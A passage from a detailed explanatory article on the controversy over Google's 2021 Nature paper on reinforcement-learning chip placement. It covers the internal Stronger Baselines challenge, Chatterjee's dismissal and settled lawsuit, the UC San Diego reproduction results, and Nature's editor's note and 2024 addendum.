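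They also started the annealer from a layout made by a quick rule, which places the macros in a spiral beginning along the edges of the block. Human engineers often keep macros near the edges too, because this leaves one open area in the middle for the standard cells. An annealer that starts this way does not spend part of its time repairing a bad layout.

The annealer and the agent then had equal computing time, on the same scale as in the *Nature* experiments, and both tried to lower the same proxy cost. The test designs were 20 of Google's private TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from a 2004 test suite derived from IBM designs. The IBM circuits are hard to place because they are crowded and contain many macros of different sizes. Annealing typically found better layouts than the agent, and sooner.

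The paper described its main result as a test of pre-training. After 48 hours of pre-training and another six of fine-tuning, the agent still did not beat an annealer that ran for six hours. The agent was pre-trained on the same blocks used for the test, which should have helped it more than practice on other blocks would. Markov describes the effect of pre-training in these experiments as small at best, and says that it did not change the comparison with annealing or RePlAce.

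The *Nature* paper reported a much larger benefit. The results may differ partly because the teams were asking different questions. Pre-training can help an agent reach a good layout sooner, even if a strong annealer ends up with a better one.

The manuscript reports tests of RePlAce on the full netlist of each IBM circuit, whereas the *Nature* comparison used a clustered netlist. It reports that RePlAce produced "26% better wirelength" than the agent with 100,000 times less computation.

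That ratio is plausible. By the *Nature* authors' way of counting, fine-tuning on one block takes up to 1,920 CPU-hours. A hundred-thousandth of that is 69 seconds on one CPU, a believable running time for RePlAce on circuits of this size.

The manuscript gives the example of a circuit called IBM10, on which the agent's wirelength was 44.1 and RePlAce's was 27.5, in the same units. RePlAce's wires were 38 percent shorter, a wider gap than the average. The authors attributed some of the extra wire to the agent's coarse grid, which would have less effect on a block with fewer small macros.

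"Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement" did not compare the agent with human engineers or commercial tools. It also did not measure timing, power or the length of the finished wires, and the IBM circuits lack the files needed to measure them. Its results therefore challenge two of the *Nature* paper's comparisons, with annealing and with RePlAce, but leave open whether Google's method produced better TPU blocks than the engineers did.

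The Google researchers who challenged the *Nature* paper may not have tested exactly the same method. They followed the paper's description and did not supply the starting positions that Google's released code later turned out to use. That was a fair reading of the published text, but it may have put the agent at a disadvantage. Cheng and colleagues at UC San Diego note that outsiders cannot repeat the experiments exactly, because the code used was internal to Google. They instead built their own annealer from the description in the challengers' manuscript.

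### Google's review of the manuscript

Around 1 November 2021, Chatterjee's group asked for permission to publish. Jay Yagnik, a vice president in the research division, set up a "resolution committee" to decide, chaired by Jon Orwant. Chatterjee objected that the committee was not independent, because Orwant and Yagnik both reported up to Dean, an author of the paper under criticism. He says Yagnik refused to set up a more independent one.

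Orwant told Chatterjee in March 2022 that the committee would not examine whether the *Nature* authors had behaved improperly, and that he should take such concerns to Employee Relations, the department that handles complaints about staff.

Goldie and colleagues call the committee independent and quote its conclusion that the manuscript's claims were "not scientifically backed by the experiments". The committee also reasoned that the manuscript's much weaker results for the agent were in question because others had reproduced the method's results on the original data. According to Goldie and colleagues, the lead authors gave the committee one-line scripts that produced significantly better results for the agent, good enough to beat the manuscript's improved annealer. They say they still don't know how the manuscript's authors arrived at their numbers.

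If the scripts worked as described, Chatterjee's group ran the agent badly and its main result does not hold. But this seems to conflict with the reconciliation study, in which annealing matched or beat the agent and a *Nature* author reproduced the result. If someone discovered better settings for the agent after March 2021, that could explain both findings. Nobody outside Google can check this, because the blocks are private.

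The committee's reporting line to Dean is a good reason not to treat its verdict as an outside review, though it does not show that the committee got the science wrong. Google could have avoided the problem by sending the manuscript to reviewers outside the company.

Goldie and colleagues date the refusal to February 2022, while Chatterjee says the committee told him on 23 March. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president at Google Research, gave Google's brief public explanation in a statement quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Google researchers fired after questioning AI*. He said, "We thoroughly vetted the original Nature paper", and that Google had rigorously investigated the manuscript's technical claims and the manuscript fell short of the company's publication standards.

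After the leak, Ghahramani also wrote on Twitter that the *Nature* work had been "independently replicated". Chatterjee calls this false, because the main results depend on designs that Google has never released. Going by Goldie and colleagues' account, another team at Google did the replication while preparing the code for release. That is a useful check, but most readers would take "independently" to mean outside the company.

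### The warnings and the dismissal

By the time of the refusal, Google had investigated Chatterjee's conduct more than once. Employee Relations first contacted him in February 2021, after a complaint that he attributes to Goldie, Mirhoseini or both. On 15 April 2021 he received a written warning for raising concerns about another team's research in "an unprofessional tone and manner", including "uncredible claims" of fraud and academic misconduct. The warning lowered his performance rating and barred him from promotion that year. Google also accused him of calling the project a "train wreck" and a "tire fire", which he denies.

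The two sides disagree about what Chatterjee told Google's investigator. Goldie and colleagues quote the investigator's statement that Chatterjee suspected fraud but said he "did not have evidence to support his suspicion". Chatterjee says he never made such an admission and had extensive evidence. Collins, the manager who delivered the warning, had defended Chatterjee in the earlier email discussion.

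Chatterjee continued to raise concerns after the *Nature* paper appeared. On 13 June 2021 he emailed Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to ask that Dean step back from the matter because of a conflict of interest. He also asked to post the weaknesses of the commercial-tool study on an internal mailing list, and says that Yagnik told him not to. That November, a second investigation found that he had not violated company policy, though Google upheld the earlier warning. A third began in March 2022. Chatterjee says it was over an accusation that he had used the word "fraud" at a committee meeting.

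When the committee rejected the manuscript, Chatterjee said he would take the issue to Pichai and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google fired him the same month. His complaint gives the date as 23 May 2022, but this must be a mistake for 23 March, since he filed the suit on 6 May.

Chatterjee alleges that one of his co-authors, Yazdanbakhsh, suffered as well. Yazdanbakhsh had taken his name off the annealing report at the request of his manager, James Laudon, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper. In June 2021 Yazdanbakhsh asked to have it restored and wrote that he feared retaliation. Chatterjee believes that Laudon later told Yazdanbakhsh he would not be promoted, partly because of the time he had spent on *Stronger Baselines*.

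The New York Times made the firing public on 2 May 2022. Google told Reuters that it had dismissed Chatterjee after colleagues accused him of harassing behaviour, but declined to give its reason, Inquirer reported. Goldie told the Times that he had harassed her and Mirhoseini for years by spreading misinformation about them. She also said that their paper had passed peer review and that Google had built chips with the method and was already running them in its data centres, according to Silicon UK's *Google Fires Senior Researcher In Latest AI Row*. Later that month, Wired reported that the paper's lead authors had called his complaints a "campaign of misinformation".

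Chatterjee's lawyer, Laurie Burgess, denied the harassment allegations and said that he had only wanted transparency about the science. Both accounts could be partly true, because he could have raised a valid technical objection and still treated colleagues badly. Two years of fraud accusations would also distress researchers who had done nothing wrong. In the emails that Chatterjee reproduces, managers who had read the same exchange disagreed about his conduct. The public evidence does not settle whether he harassed anyone.

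### The lawsuit

Chatterjee sued in the California Superior Court for Santa Clara County. By February 2023 he was pursuing two claims, one under a California law that protects whistleblowers and one for wrongful termination in violation of public policy. Google had already won dismissal of some other claims.

He argued that Google's statements about the method could mislead Alphabet's shareholders, partly because the company had publicly promised them high standards of scientific work. He made a more specific allegation about Company S, which was discussing a cloud-computing contract with Google. He feared that Company S would sign because it believed Google had a revolutionary placement method. He puts the contract at $120 million in one place, and at $120 million a year in an email quoted in the complaint.

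The emails he quotes on this point are more ambiguous than he suggests. On 1 September 2020 his supervisor, Anand Babu, told Goldie and Mirhoseini that Google should make clear to Company S that the method did not win on every block. Goldie replied that they had no evidence on whether it would work beyond Google's own AI chips, and that she preferred to make no claim. She suggested keeping Babu's original wording, that the method had compared favourably overall with Company S's tool. She expected that if Google also said it did not want to turn the method into a product for now, Company S would conclude that the method did not compare "*that* favorably".

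Chatterjee wanted Google to tell Company S outright that the method had no overwhelming advantage. His version would have been more honest, because Goldie's left the company to work out the weaker result for itself. But her reply does not read like a plan to oversell the method, since she expected the company to be only modestly impressed. Chatterjee also wrote in his June 2021 email to Pichai that he and Babu had already told Company S their main findings, with the team's agreement. That makes it harder to argue that the company was deceived, though he could still say it learned the truth only because his team insisted.

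Google asked the court to throw out the remaining claims, arguing that the dispute was an internal matter because it was "a disagreement between scientists over the better way to design computer chips". On 19 July 2023 Judge Frederick Chung rejected the request in a tentative ruling, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). Chung did not accept Google's assumption that a personnel matter could not also be a report of unlawful conduct. He found that Chatterjee had adequately supported his claim of retaliation for refusing to take part in an unlawful act.

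At that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, would support a claim. Even a trial might not have settled the technical dispute. The whistleblower law protects an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that he is reporting a violation, so Chatterjee could have won without proving that the *Nature* paper was fraudulent or even wrong. Google could have won by showing that it would have fired him for his conduct anyway.

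Google and Chatterjee settled the entire case, according to a notice recorded in the court file on 13 May 2024. No court ruled on whether the *Nature* paper's scientific claims were true or whether anyone at Google had committed fraud.

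## The code release and the first reproduction at UC San Diego, 2022 to 2023

In January 2022, Google released Circuit Training, a version of its code with a permissive open-source licence, as AB Open's *Google Research Releases Circuit Training* reported. This let researchers outside Google run the placement method for the first time, about two months before Google fired Chatterjee. Andrew Kahng's group at UC San Diego rebuilt several parts missing from the release and published its first assessment of the method in March 2023. Kahng had reviewed the *Nature* paper and co-written RePlAce, so he had some stake in the outcome, though his group published its scripts and results for others to check.

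### What Google released

Circuit Training contained the learning agent, the program that trains it, and one design, Ariane, with its standard cells already grouped into clusters. TF-Agents, a Google team that builds reinforcement learning software, wrote the released code. According to *Circuit Training*, the team replicated the *Nature* results with the original code, then rewrote the code and replicated them again. Google released the rewrite instead of the code that had produced the published results because the rewrite did not depend on the company's internal systems.

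Google withheld the five test blocks, the 20 pre-training blocks, the pre-trained agent and the pre-training code. It also left out its simulated annealing program and the tools for converting other designs into Circuit Training's format. The developers listed the tools for clustering a new design as "coming soon".

Google released only a compiled version of the program that positions the clusters and calculates the proxy cost, which is hard for people to read. The agent learns entirely from that program's scores, so outsiders could not see exactly what they were training it to do.

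The developers reported new results for Ariane. They trained the agent from scratch nine times and got average scores of 0.1013 for wirelength, 0.9174 for congestion and 0.5502 for density. All three are lower than the paper's averages for a pre-trained agent, and with congestion and density each weighted at 0.5, the total proxy cost falls from 0.892 to 0.835. The developers attributed the lower scores to improvements in the code. But these are proxy costs for a single design, so they do not help anyone check the paper's comparisons with human engineers or RePlAce.

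Mirhoseini and Goldie presented the release at a chip-design conference in March 2022, in *An Open-Source Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Chip Placement*. The anonymous draft of *Stronger Baselines* appeared online during the same conference, also without code, so outsiders could not settle the matter from either side's experiments.

### Where the code differed from the paper

*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) lists several differences between Circuit Training and the *Nature* paper. One is in the graph given to the neural network. The released code links only directly connected components and ignores the register distances described in *Nature*, so its agent lacks the timing information those distances provided.

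The paper also puts the centre of every macro and cluster at the centre of a grid square. The code requires this only for macros, and clusters can go anywhere in the block.

The weights in the proxy cost had changed as well. The paper gives 0.01 for both congestion and density, but the code used 0.5 for congestion and 1.0 for density. Google engineers advised the UC San Diego team to use 0.5 for both, which it did. Google Research's *Circuit training for Ariane RISC-V* explains that the developers raised the weights to make training on Ariane more stable, but gives the paper's original values as 0.1, not 0.01.

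Other differences were small. For example, the code averages the highest 5 percent of the congestion values, rather than the 10 percent given in the paper. The team did not think this affected its conclusions.

### Rebuilding the missing parts

Kahng's group opened a public repository called MacroPlacement in June 2022 and kept a dated log of its work, titled *Our Progress*. TILOS, a research institute, hosts the project. Google engineers had been answering the group's questions since April, and the group later thanked eleven of them by name, including Mirhoseini and Goldie.

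To recover the proxy cost, the team gave Google's compiled program layouts whose wire lengths it could calculate itself, and worked out the formula that linked the two. For wirelength it arrived at

wirelength = (1 / number of nets) × sum over all nets of [weight × HPWL / (block width + block height)]

The weight allows one connection to a cluster to stand for several wires.

Congestion was harder to reproduce because Google's program draws a rough route for every net whose pins lie in more than one grid square. It joins two squares with an L-shaped route, has special patterns for three, and splits larger nets into separate routes from the square where the signal starts. It then adds the wiring space that the macros block. By 25 August the team had reproduced all three parts of the proxy cost, and its results differed from Google's by less than one part in ten million. A Google engineer,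 Mustafa Yazgan, had reviewed the congestion rules.

The team also rebuilt the force-directed placer. All the clusters start at the centre of the block. Connected objects attract each other with a force proportional to the distance between their pins, and overlapping objects repel each other. In each round, the program scales the forces so that the farthest any cluster can move in one direction is

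maximum move = max(block width, block height) / number of rounds

It cancels any move that would take a cluster outside the block.

The team implemented annealing as *Stronger Baselines* describes it, with five kinds of move. It ran 320 searches in parallel for 12.5 hours, some starting from the spiral layout and others with the macros packed from one corner, and kept the layout with the lowest proxy cost.

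To check that it was running Google's code properly, the team sent Google its own version of Ariane, already clustered. Google's engineers trained the agent on it in-house, and the two training curves were similar, with final proxy costs of 0.790 at UC San Diego and 0.800 at Google. The similar results make a basic mistake in the team's setup unlikely, at least on Ariane, but they don't show that either run matched the system Google had used for the *Nature* paper.

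### The starting positions

The most disputed difference was in what the program received before the agent began work. Kahng saw a clustering script at a meeting at Google on 19 May 2022. Google released it publicly on 10 June, and the UC San Diego team saw that the script's input included the x and y coordinates of every component. A month later, Google confirmed in its documentation that the input netlist had to be already placed.

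The *Nature* paper does not mention this requirement. The coordinates normally come from physical synthesis, in which a commercial tool turns the circuit description into a netlist while placing the components. In the UC San Diego tests, Cadence's CMP placed the macros and another Cadence tool placed the cells. If the agent benefited from those positions, some of the credit for its layouts would belong to a commercial product.

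Circuit Training uses the coordinates when it forms clusters. After hMETIS divides the netlist, the program breaks up any cluster whose width or height exceeds a quarter of the side of a square block, then merges very small clusters with their neighbours. Both steps require at least approximate cell positions.

To measure the effect, the team replaced the real coordinates on Ariane by putting every component at the same point, first near the middle of the block and then at each of two opposite corners. The finished wires were 10.3, 7.2 and 8.2 percent longer than with the commercial tool's positions. Cheng and colleagues describe these figures as reductions, but as a share of the longer wire length, the savings are 6.8 to 9.4 percent.

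These figures come from one run per case. In the team's repeat runs on Ariane, with a tighter clock, the standard deviation of routed wirelength was about 5 percent. All three results were worse, which still suggests a real effect, but its size is uncertain.

Another experiment in the log gave a conflicting result. The team used hMETIS alone to make the same number of clusters, without coordinates or the steps that break up and merge clusters, and the wires were only 0.2 percent longer than in the original run. False positions may therefore do harm even if missing positions do not, because putting every cell at one point gives the clustering program misleading information about which cells are neighbours. The conference paper does not include this result, which would have made the estimate of up to 10 percent look much less secure.

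After the paper came out, critics called the single-point layouts "impossible". The team then tried a milder test, shuffling the positions of 1, 5 or 15 percent of the components. TILOS reports that this did not consistently lengthen the wires but did worsen the other measurements. With 15 percent shuffled, training on Ariane took 52 hours, up from 32.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean later replied that the starting positions were unimportant, because the method used them only to adjust the clusters and worked as well without them. The developers had already written in *Circuit Training* that they had found clustering helpful but that users could skip it. For Ariane, the hMETIS experiment supports the claim that the positions were unimportant, and the team returned to the question in its 2025 study. The paper should have mentioned the positions even if they make no difference to quality, because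 nobody could reproduce the published procedure without knowing its inputs.

### The 2023 assessment

Kahng presented the results at the International Symposium on Physical Design on 28 March 2023, according to *Communications of the ACM* (2023). When someone asked whether *Nature* should amend or retract the paper, he said that was for the journal and the Google authors to decide.

The team tested Ariane and two larger designs, BlackParrot (220 macros) and MemPool Group. It laid out each one in NanGate45, an open 45-nanometre technology, and in a commercial 12-nanometre technology from GlobalFoundries, making six test cases. Components filled 68 percent of each block, as in Google's Ariane. The team compared Google's method with CMP, RePlAce, annealing, human experts and Nvidia's AutoDMP. It measured every layout after full routing, a later stage than the one Google had used.

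These are the results in the open technology. Slack is negative here, so values closer to zero are better.

| Design | Placer | Routed wirelength (m) | Power (mW) | WNS (ps) | TNS (ns) | Proxy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | Circuit Training | 4.89 | 829 | −79 | −25.8 | 0.857 |
| Ariane | CMP | 4.06 | 852 | −154 | −196.5 | 1.269 |
| Ariane | RePlAce | 4.61 | 844 | −103 | −69.9 | 1.453 |
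| Ariane | Annealing | 4.01 | 832 | −111 | −87.0 | 0.752 |
| Ariane | AutoDMP | 3.76 | 822 | −95 | −37.5 | 1.247 |
| Ariane | Human | 4.68 | 832 | −88 | −46.8 | 1.158 |
| BlackParrot | Circuit Training | 36.8 | 4,627 | −185 | −1,041 | 1.021 |
| BlackParrot | CMP | 23.1 | 4,429 | −144 | −356 | 1.022 |
| BlackParrot | RePlAce | 33.0 | 4,592 | −252 | −6,723 | 1.346 |
| BlackParrot | Annealing | 30.9 | 4,524 | −156 | −1,840 | 0.921 |
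| BlackParrot | AutoDMP | 23.4 | 4,439 | −190 | −1,183 | 1.007 |
| BlackParrot | Human | 25.9 | 4,470 | −97 | −322 | 1.275 |
| MemPool Group | Circuit Training | 123.3 | 2,761 | −69 | −119.3 | 1.253 |
| MemPool Group | CMP | 102.9 | 2,587 | −20 | −1.0 | 1.571 |
| MemPool Group | Annealing | 125.7 | 2,806 | −124 | −11.7 | 1.489 |
| MemPool Group | AutoDMP | 111.0 | 2,659 | −115 | −43.4 | 1.782 |
| MemPool Group | Human | 107.6 | 2,640 | −49 | −11.9 | 1.733 |

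RePlAce failed to finish on MemPool Group. Circuit Training's layout of that design had about 5,000 violations of manufacturing rules, annealing's had about 45,000 and AutoDMP's had about 31,000, so none was ready to build.

On the two larger designs, human experts beat the agent on every measure in the table except proxy cost. In the open technology, their wires were 30 percent shorter on BlackParrot and 13 percent shorter on MemPool Group. In the commercial technology, they were 36 and 11 percent shorter. The agent did better on Ariane, where it had the best WNS and TNS of all six placers in the open technology, but it also had the longest wires.

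CMP produced shorter wires than the agent in all six cases, by 14 to 41 percent. Its timing was much better than the agent's on BlackParrot and MemPool Group in the open technology but worse on Ariane in both technologies. RePlAce produced shorter wires than the agent in three of the four cases it finished but had worse TNS in three, much as in Google's own tests.

The comparison with annealing was closer. Annealing reached a lower proxy cost in four of six cases and shorter wires in five, while the agent had better TNS in four. Both of the agent's wins on proxy cost came on MemPool Group, where it trained for 81 hours while annealing stopped after its usual 12.5 hours. A longer annealing run might have closed the gap.

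In the commercial technology, the original clock target for BlackParrot was so lenient that every placer met it. The team adjusted the targets for the two larger designs in May 2023 and reran the tests. The human layouts still had shorter wires and better timing than the agent's, but the agent had better TNS than both annealing and CMP on both designs. The conference paper came too early to include this result.

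In slides for the talk, Cheng and colleagues give running times on Ariane of 32 hours for the agent, about 3 minutes for CMP, 4 for RePlAce and 17 for AutoDMP. The agent's figure covers only training, not the time spent producing starting positions. Annealing also needed a lot of computing, at 4,000 CPU-thread-hours per design.

The team also repeated the *Stronger Baselines* test on the 17 IBM circuits. Annealing had a lower proxy cost than the agent on all 17 and a lower HPWL on 16. RePlAce had a lower proxy cost than either on every circuit, and its HPWL was on average 25 percent lower than the agent's. *Stronger Baselines* reports 26 percent, but the two averages may not be directly comparable because its agent did better than the UC San Diego one on 15 of the 17 circuits. On two circuits, the team tried three sets of proxy-cost weights, including the paper's, and annealing beat the agent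 with all three.

These results support the narrowest claim in the internal challenge at Google, that a well-built annealer can match or beat an agent trained from scratch at lowering the proxy cost. They also show why comparing proxy costs was not enough to judge the finished chip.

### Proxy cost, timing and chance

The agent was good at lowering the proxy cost, but a lower cost did not reliably mean a better layout. The team took 15 of the agent's layouts of Ariane, all with proxy costs below 0.9, and compared their ranking by proxy cost with their ranking by each final measurement. It used the Kendall rank correlation, which counts how often two rankings agree on a pair of layouts:

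τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. For proxy cost and routed wirelength it was 0.257. Of the 105 possible pairs, 66 agreed and 39 disagreed. The values for proxy cost and the other measures were 0.200 for WNS, 0.048 for TNS, 0.048 for power and −0.010 for cell area.

The timing figures are worse for the proxy cost than they look, because the team recorded slack as a negative number. A positive correlation therefore means that layouts with a lower proxy cost tended to have worse timing. In the log's individual results, the layout with the lower proxy cost had the worse WNS in 63 of the 105 pairs.

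With only 15 layouts, chance could easily produce values this small, positive or negative. The layouts were also similar, with proxy costs between 0.83 and 0.90. The proxy cost may still separate bad layouts from decent ones, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that lowering it from 0.87 to 0.84 makes a chip faster.

Timing also varied widely between runs. The team trained the agent six times on Ariane with the same random seed, and TNS ranged from −28 to −123 nanoseconds. Over 18 runs with three seeds, it averaged −65, with a standard deviation of 37. The −25.8 in the results table therefore came from a lucky run, and the agent's average is worse than the single results for AutoDMP and the human expert.

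Annealing averaged −116 over six runs on Ariane, so the agent's advantage there is probably real. The agent's apparent lead on BlackParrot in the table disappears in the averages, which were −1,346 for the agent and −1,250 for annealing, with standard deviations of 915 and 674.

Ariane is also an easy design. When the team randomly swapped macros of the same size in the agent's layouts, the wires got 16 percent longer on Ariane and 34 percent longer on BlackParrot. On MemPool Group, the design tool could not complete any of the shuffled layouts. So a good result on Ariane, the only design Google had released, is weak evidence about harder blocks.

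### Limits of the tests

The team did not pre-train the agent, although pre-training was central to the *Nature* paper. Goldie and Mirhoseini objected to this in a statement four days before the talk. According to *Communications of the ACM*, the team replied that it had neither Google's 20 training blocks nor the code. The team could have tried to write its own pre-training code and use open designs, but that would have tested a different system.

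It is unclear how much pre-training would have helped. According to Google's slides on *Circuit Training*, it cuts the number of training rounds from tens of thousands to hundreds, which is mainly a gain in speed. The developers had also reported that the released code, trained from scratch on Ariane, did as well as the paper's pre-trained agent. Nobody had published a similar comparison for BlackParrot or MemPool Group, where the agent did worst.

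The team also had fewer machines. Google's instructions for Ariane call for eight graphics processors and 20 servers running 500 programs that try out layouts for the agent to learn from. UC San Diego used eight graphics processors of the same model but only 26 of these programs, on two servers. According to Google Research, using fewer programs slows training without lowering the quality of the result. But the *Nature* experiments used 16 graphics processors per block, and according to Google's slides, adding more graphics processors produces better final layouts.

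Finally, the tests included none of the TPU blocks from the *Nature* paper, and both manufacturing technologies were older than the sub-10-nanometre ones Google worked with. The agent might suit TPU blocks better than open processors. The team's closest substitute was Google's released version of Ariane, which appears from the names in its files to use a 7-nanometre technology. In April 2023 the team reported an HPWL of 1.12 metres for the agent after about 31 hours, 0.92 for RePlAce after 81 seconds and 0.75 for CMP after about five minutes. It did not report timing or power for those layouts.

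## What Nature did: correction, editor's note, retracted commentary and addendum

The Register's *Google's claims of super-human AI chip layout back under the microscope* (2023) first reported that *Nature* was examining the paper on 27 March 2023, a day before Kahng presented the UC San Diego results. The examination lasted more than a year and ended with an addendum in which the Google authors supplied some of the details missing from their 2021 paper. *Nature* did not retract the paper, and it has never publicly explained what its investigation found.

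### The notices a journal can publish

When a journal changes a published paper or has doubts about it, it normally attaches a notice, and the type of notice depends on how serious the problem is. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, defines most types on a policy page, *Corrections, Retractions and Matters Arising*. A correction fixes errors that affect a paper's accuracy without substantially invalidating its conclusion. A retraction means something has substantially undermined the paper's interpretation or conclusion.

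The publisher describes retraction as a neutral tool for correcting the literature and tells editors to decide by whether they still have confidence in the work. An editor can therefore retract a paper without finding that anyone cheated, and a finding that the authors were honest does not show that their conclusions are right.

A journal can publish two kinds of notice while it is still investigating a paper. It uses an editor's note to alert readers that it has opened an inquiry. The note appears only on the web version of the article, so someone reading a saved PDF won't see it, and databases don't index it. An editorial expression of concern is a stronger warning, used for serious concerns about a paper's integrity. It has its own permanent identifier (DOI), is indexed in databases such as PubMed and Scopus, and can be the final outcome of the investigation.

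According to Cambridge University Press' *Corrections, retractions and removals*, a typical reason for an expression of concern is that an investigation cannot get conclusive evidence about a paper's reliability, or will not get it for a long time. From the outside, that seems to fit a paper with private test data well. *Nature* chose the milder editor's note, but its editors may have had evidence that outsiders lacked.

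An addendum adds information that the authors left out of a paper. It is not meant to contradict the paper or correct errors, so a journal that publishes one is treating the paper as incomplete rather than wrong. The Royal Society's *Correcting the literature* groups addenda with corrections and retractions as formal notices that have their own DOIs, and describes an editor's note as a less formal communication.

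Springer Nature's journals follow guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which recommends telling readers about a long investigation before it ends. COPE has updated its retraction guidelines and added separate guidance on expressions of concern, according to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*.

### The 2022 correction and the release of the reviews

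*Nature* first amended the paper in spring 2022, with an author correction that did not change the results. The code, which the 2021 text had offered on reasonable request, was now listed as publicly available. In April *Nature* also released the peer review file, ten months after publication. Both steps came within weeks of the *Stronger Baselines* leak, but there is no public evidence that the leak prompted them.

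In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov objects that the amended statement promised more than the release contained. That was true at the time, because Google did not release its clustering script until June.

The corrected paper still did not mention the starting positions either. Google mentioned them in its code documentation from July 2022, but the authors did not acknowledge them in *Nature* until 26 months later.

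### The editor's note and the retracted commentary

On 20 September 2023 *Nature* added an editor's note to the paper, warning readers that "the performance claims in this article have been called into question". The editors were investigating, and wrote that "if appropriate, editorial action will be taken once this investigation is complete".

The warning concerned only how well the method performed. The editors did not mention fraud, missing code or the starting positions, or say whether the performance claims were wrong. The warning came almost six months after The Register's report. Markov accuses *Nature* of being slow to enforce its own policies, and the delay does seem hard to justify when a note commits the journal to so little.

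Kahng retracted his 2021 commentary the next day. According to the retraction notice, his assessment had changed because of new information about the paper's methods that became available after publication. The notice also said that *Nature* was independently investigating the performance claims.

The new information may well have been the starting positions, which Kahng learned of only after he had reviewed the manuscript. By September 2023 he also had his own group's unfavourable results.

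His change of mind carries some weight, since he knew the paper well and had publicly welcomed it. But he also led the UC San Diego study, so the two are not separate pieces of evidence. Withdrawing his commentary did not change the status of the Google paper itself.

A *Nature* spokesperson told Retraction Watch (*Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*, 2023) that the journal takes all such concerns seriously but could not discuss particular papers during an assessment. Google pointed to an earlier statement in which Ghahramani stood by the peer-reviewed results. Goldie pointed to a statement she and Mirhoseini had issued that March, in which they argued that manufacturing chips with the method's layouts validated it far more strongly than the evidence in almost any paper could.

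### What is known about the investigation

Goldie and colleagues write that *Nature* started a second peer review of their paper in September 2023 and finished it in April 2024, "entirely in our favor". Almost all the public information about this review comes from them.

They quote as evidence a message dated 12 April 2024 from Karl Ziemelis, *Nature*'s chief physical sciences editor, who wrote that "the best way forward" was an addendum. He ruled out a correction because the journal had "established that there is little that actually needs correcting".

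This was a good outcome for the authors, because after about seven months of review the editors chose a type of notice that does not imply an error. There is no particular reason to doubt the quotation, but it is one sentence from a private message, selected by people it favours. "Little" also does not mean "nothing", and Ziemelis does not explain in that sentence how the reviewers judged the paper's comparisons with human engineers, RePlAce and annealing.

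Nobody has publicly identified the second set of reviewers. Goldie and colleagues do not say how many there were, whether any specialised in chip placement, or what material they saw. If the reviewers examined Google's private blocks and asked for new runs, their review would be strong evidence that the performance claims hold up. If they read only the paper, the complaints and the authors' replies, it would mostly show that the replies were plausible.

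It is also unclear whether the reviewers heard from the UC San Diego team or had the *Stronger Baselines* results. Goldie and colleagues cite Ziemelis's conclusion as a personal communication, which suggests there was no published decision to cite.

The editor's note stayed up for more than five months after the message. If the authors' dates are right, *Nature* was telling readers all summer that it was investigating claims it had already reached a view on. Preparing the addendum probably took some of that time. The delay was unfair to the authors, and the note's late arrival had also been unhelpful to readers.

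### Who wrote the addendum and how Google presented it

*Nature* published the addendum on 26 September 2024 and removed the editor's note without explanation. The addendum has the same twenty authors as the 2021 paper, with Goldie listed first instead of Mirhoseini. It is the authors' account of their own work, not a report by the editors on their investigation.

Google DeepMind announced the addendum in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, which describes it as providing more about the method and its effect on the field. The announcement also introduced the name AlphaChip and a downloadable pre-trained agent. Dean publicised the "exciting updates" on X the same day, and critics soon renewed their objections, according to *Updates Spark Uproar* in Communications of the ACM.

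Markov writes that the addendum largely repeats Goldie and Mirhoseini's statement of March 2023. In November 2024 Goldie and colleagues restated their case in *That Chip Has Sailed*, with more of the technical reasoning.

### Starting positions and the extra TPU block

In the addendum, Goldie and colleagues acknowledged that the method had used initial positions, but wrote that it did so only to even out cluster sizes. They stressed that the agent never saw these positions and did not place the standard cells itself.

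They also tested the method without any positions. They skipped the step that evens out the clusters and had hMETIS make more balanced clusters in the first place. To do this, they set hMETIS's UBfactor, which ranges from 1 to 49, to 1. Lower values give more even clusters, and the *Nature* experiments had used 5.

The test block came from TPU v6, a later chip than those in the 2021 paper. Values closer to zero are better throughout.

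| Measure | With starting positions | Without starting positions |
|---|---|---|
| Wirelength | 5,176 | 5,133 |
| WNS | −0.046 | −0.048 |
| TNS | −2.466 | −2.583 |
| Density | 23.830 | 23.827 |
| Horizontal congestion | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Vertical congestion | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without the positions, the wires were 0.8 percent shorter, worst negative slack was 4 percent worse and total negative slack was 5 percent worse. The authors concluded that removing the positions did no harm and reported that Google had already dropped the step from its production work.

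This appears to be the extra TPU block that Markov criticises in his comments on the addendum. He argues that one more private block with undisclosed statistics cannot support any conclusion. The experiment does have obvious limits, because Goldie and colleagues give a single set of results for each version and do not say how many macros the block has.

Chance could also hide a real effect. In repeated UC San Diego runs on Ariane, routed wirelength had a standard deviation of about 5 percent. If results on the TPU block varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 7 percent (√2 × 5). A gap of 0.8 percent would then be consistent with the positions making no difference, but also with a benefit of several percent.

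Even so, Markov dismisses the result too quickly, because the UC San Diego team found much the same thing. When it clustered Ariane with hMETIS alone, the wires were only 0.2 percent longer. Two opposing groups, working on different designs, found that the method could work without the positions if hMETIS made the clusters sensibly.

But neither experiment measured how much the positions helped on the five blocks in the 2021 paper. The TPU v6 test changed the clustering setting as well as removing the positions, so it shows that a slightly altered method works without them, which is useful for future designs. Google would have to rerun the original blocks to find out what the positions contributed to the published results.

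### Pre-training and computing resources

Goldie and colleagues have responded to the unfavourable reproductions mainly by arguing that outsiders did not run the method properly. They say the UC San Diego tests were like judging AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, by a version that had never seen a game of Go. They also cite the *Nature* paper's experiment on Ariane, where pre-training saved more than 30 hours, though the paper measured quality in that experiment only by proxy cost.

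Markov cites Google's 2022 follow-up research, by Summer Yue and colleagues, as evidence against the idea that pre-training produces better layouts. By his account, pre-training on a varied set of TPU blocks made the agent faster but didn't improve its results, and pre-training on earlier versions of the same design improved them slightly.

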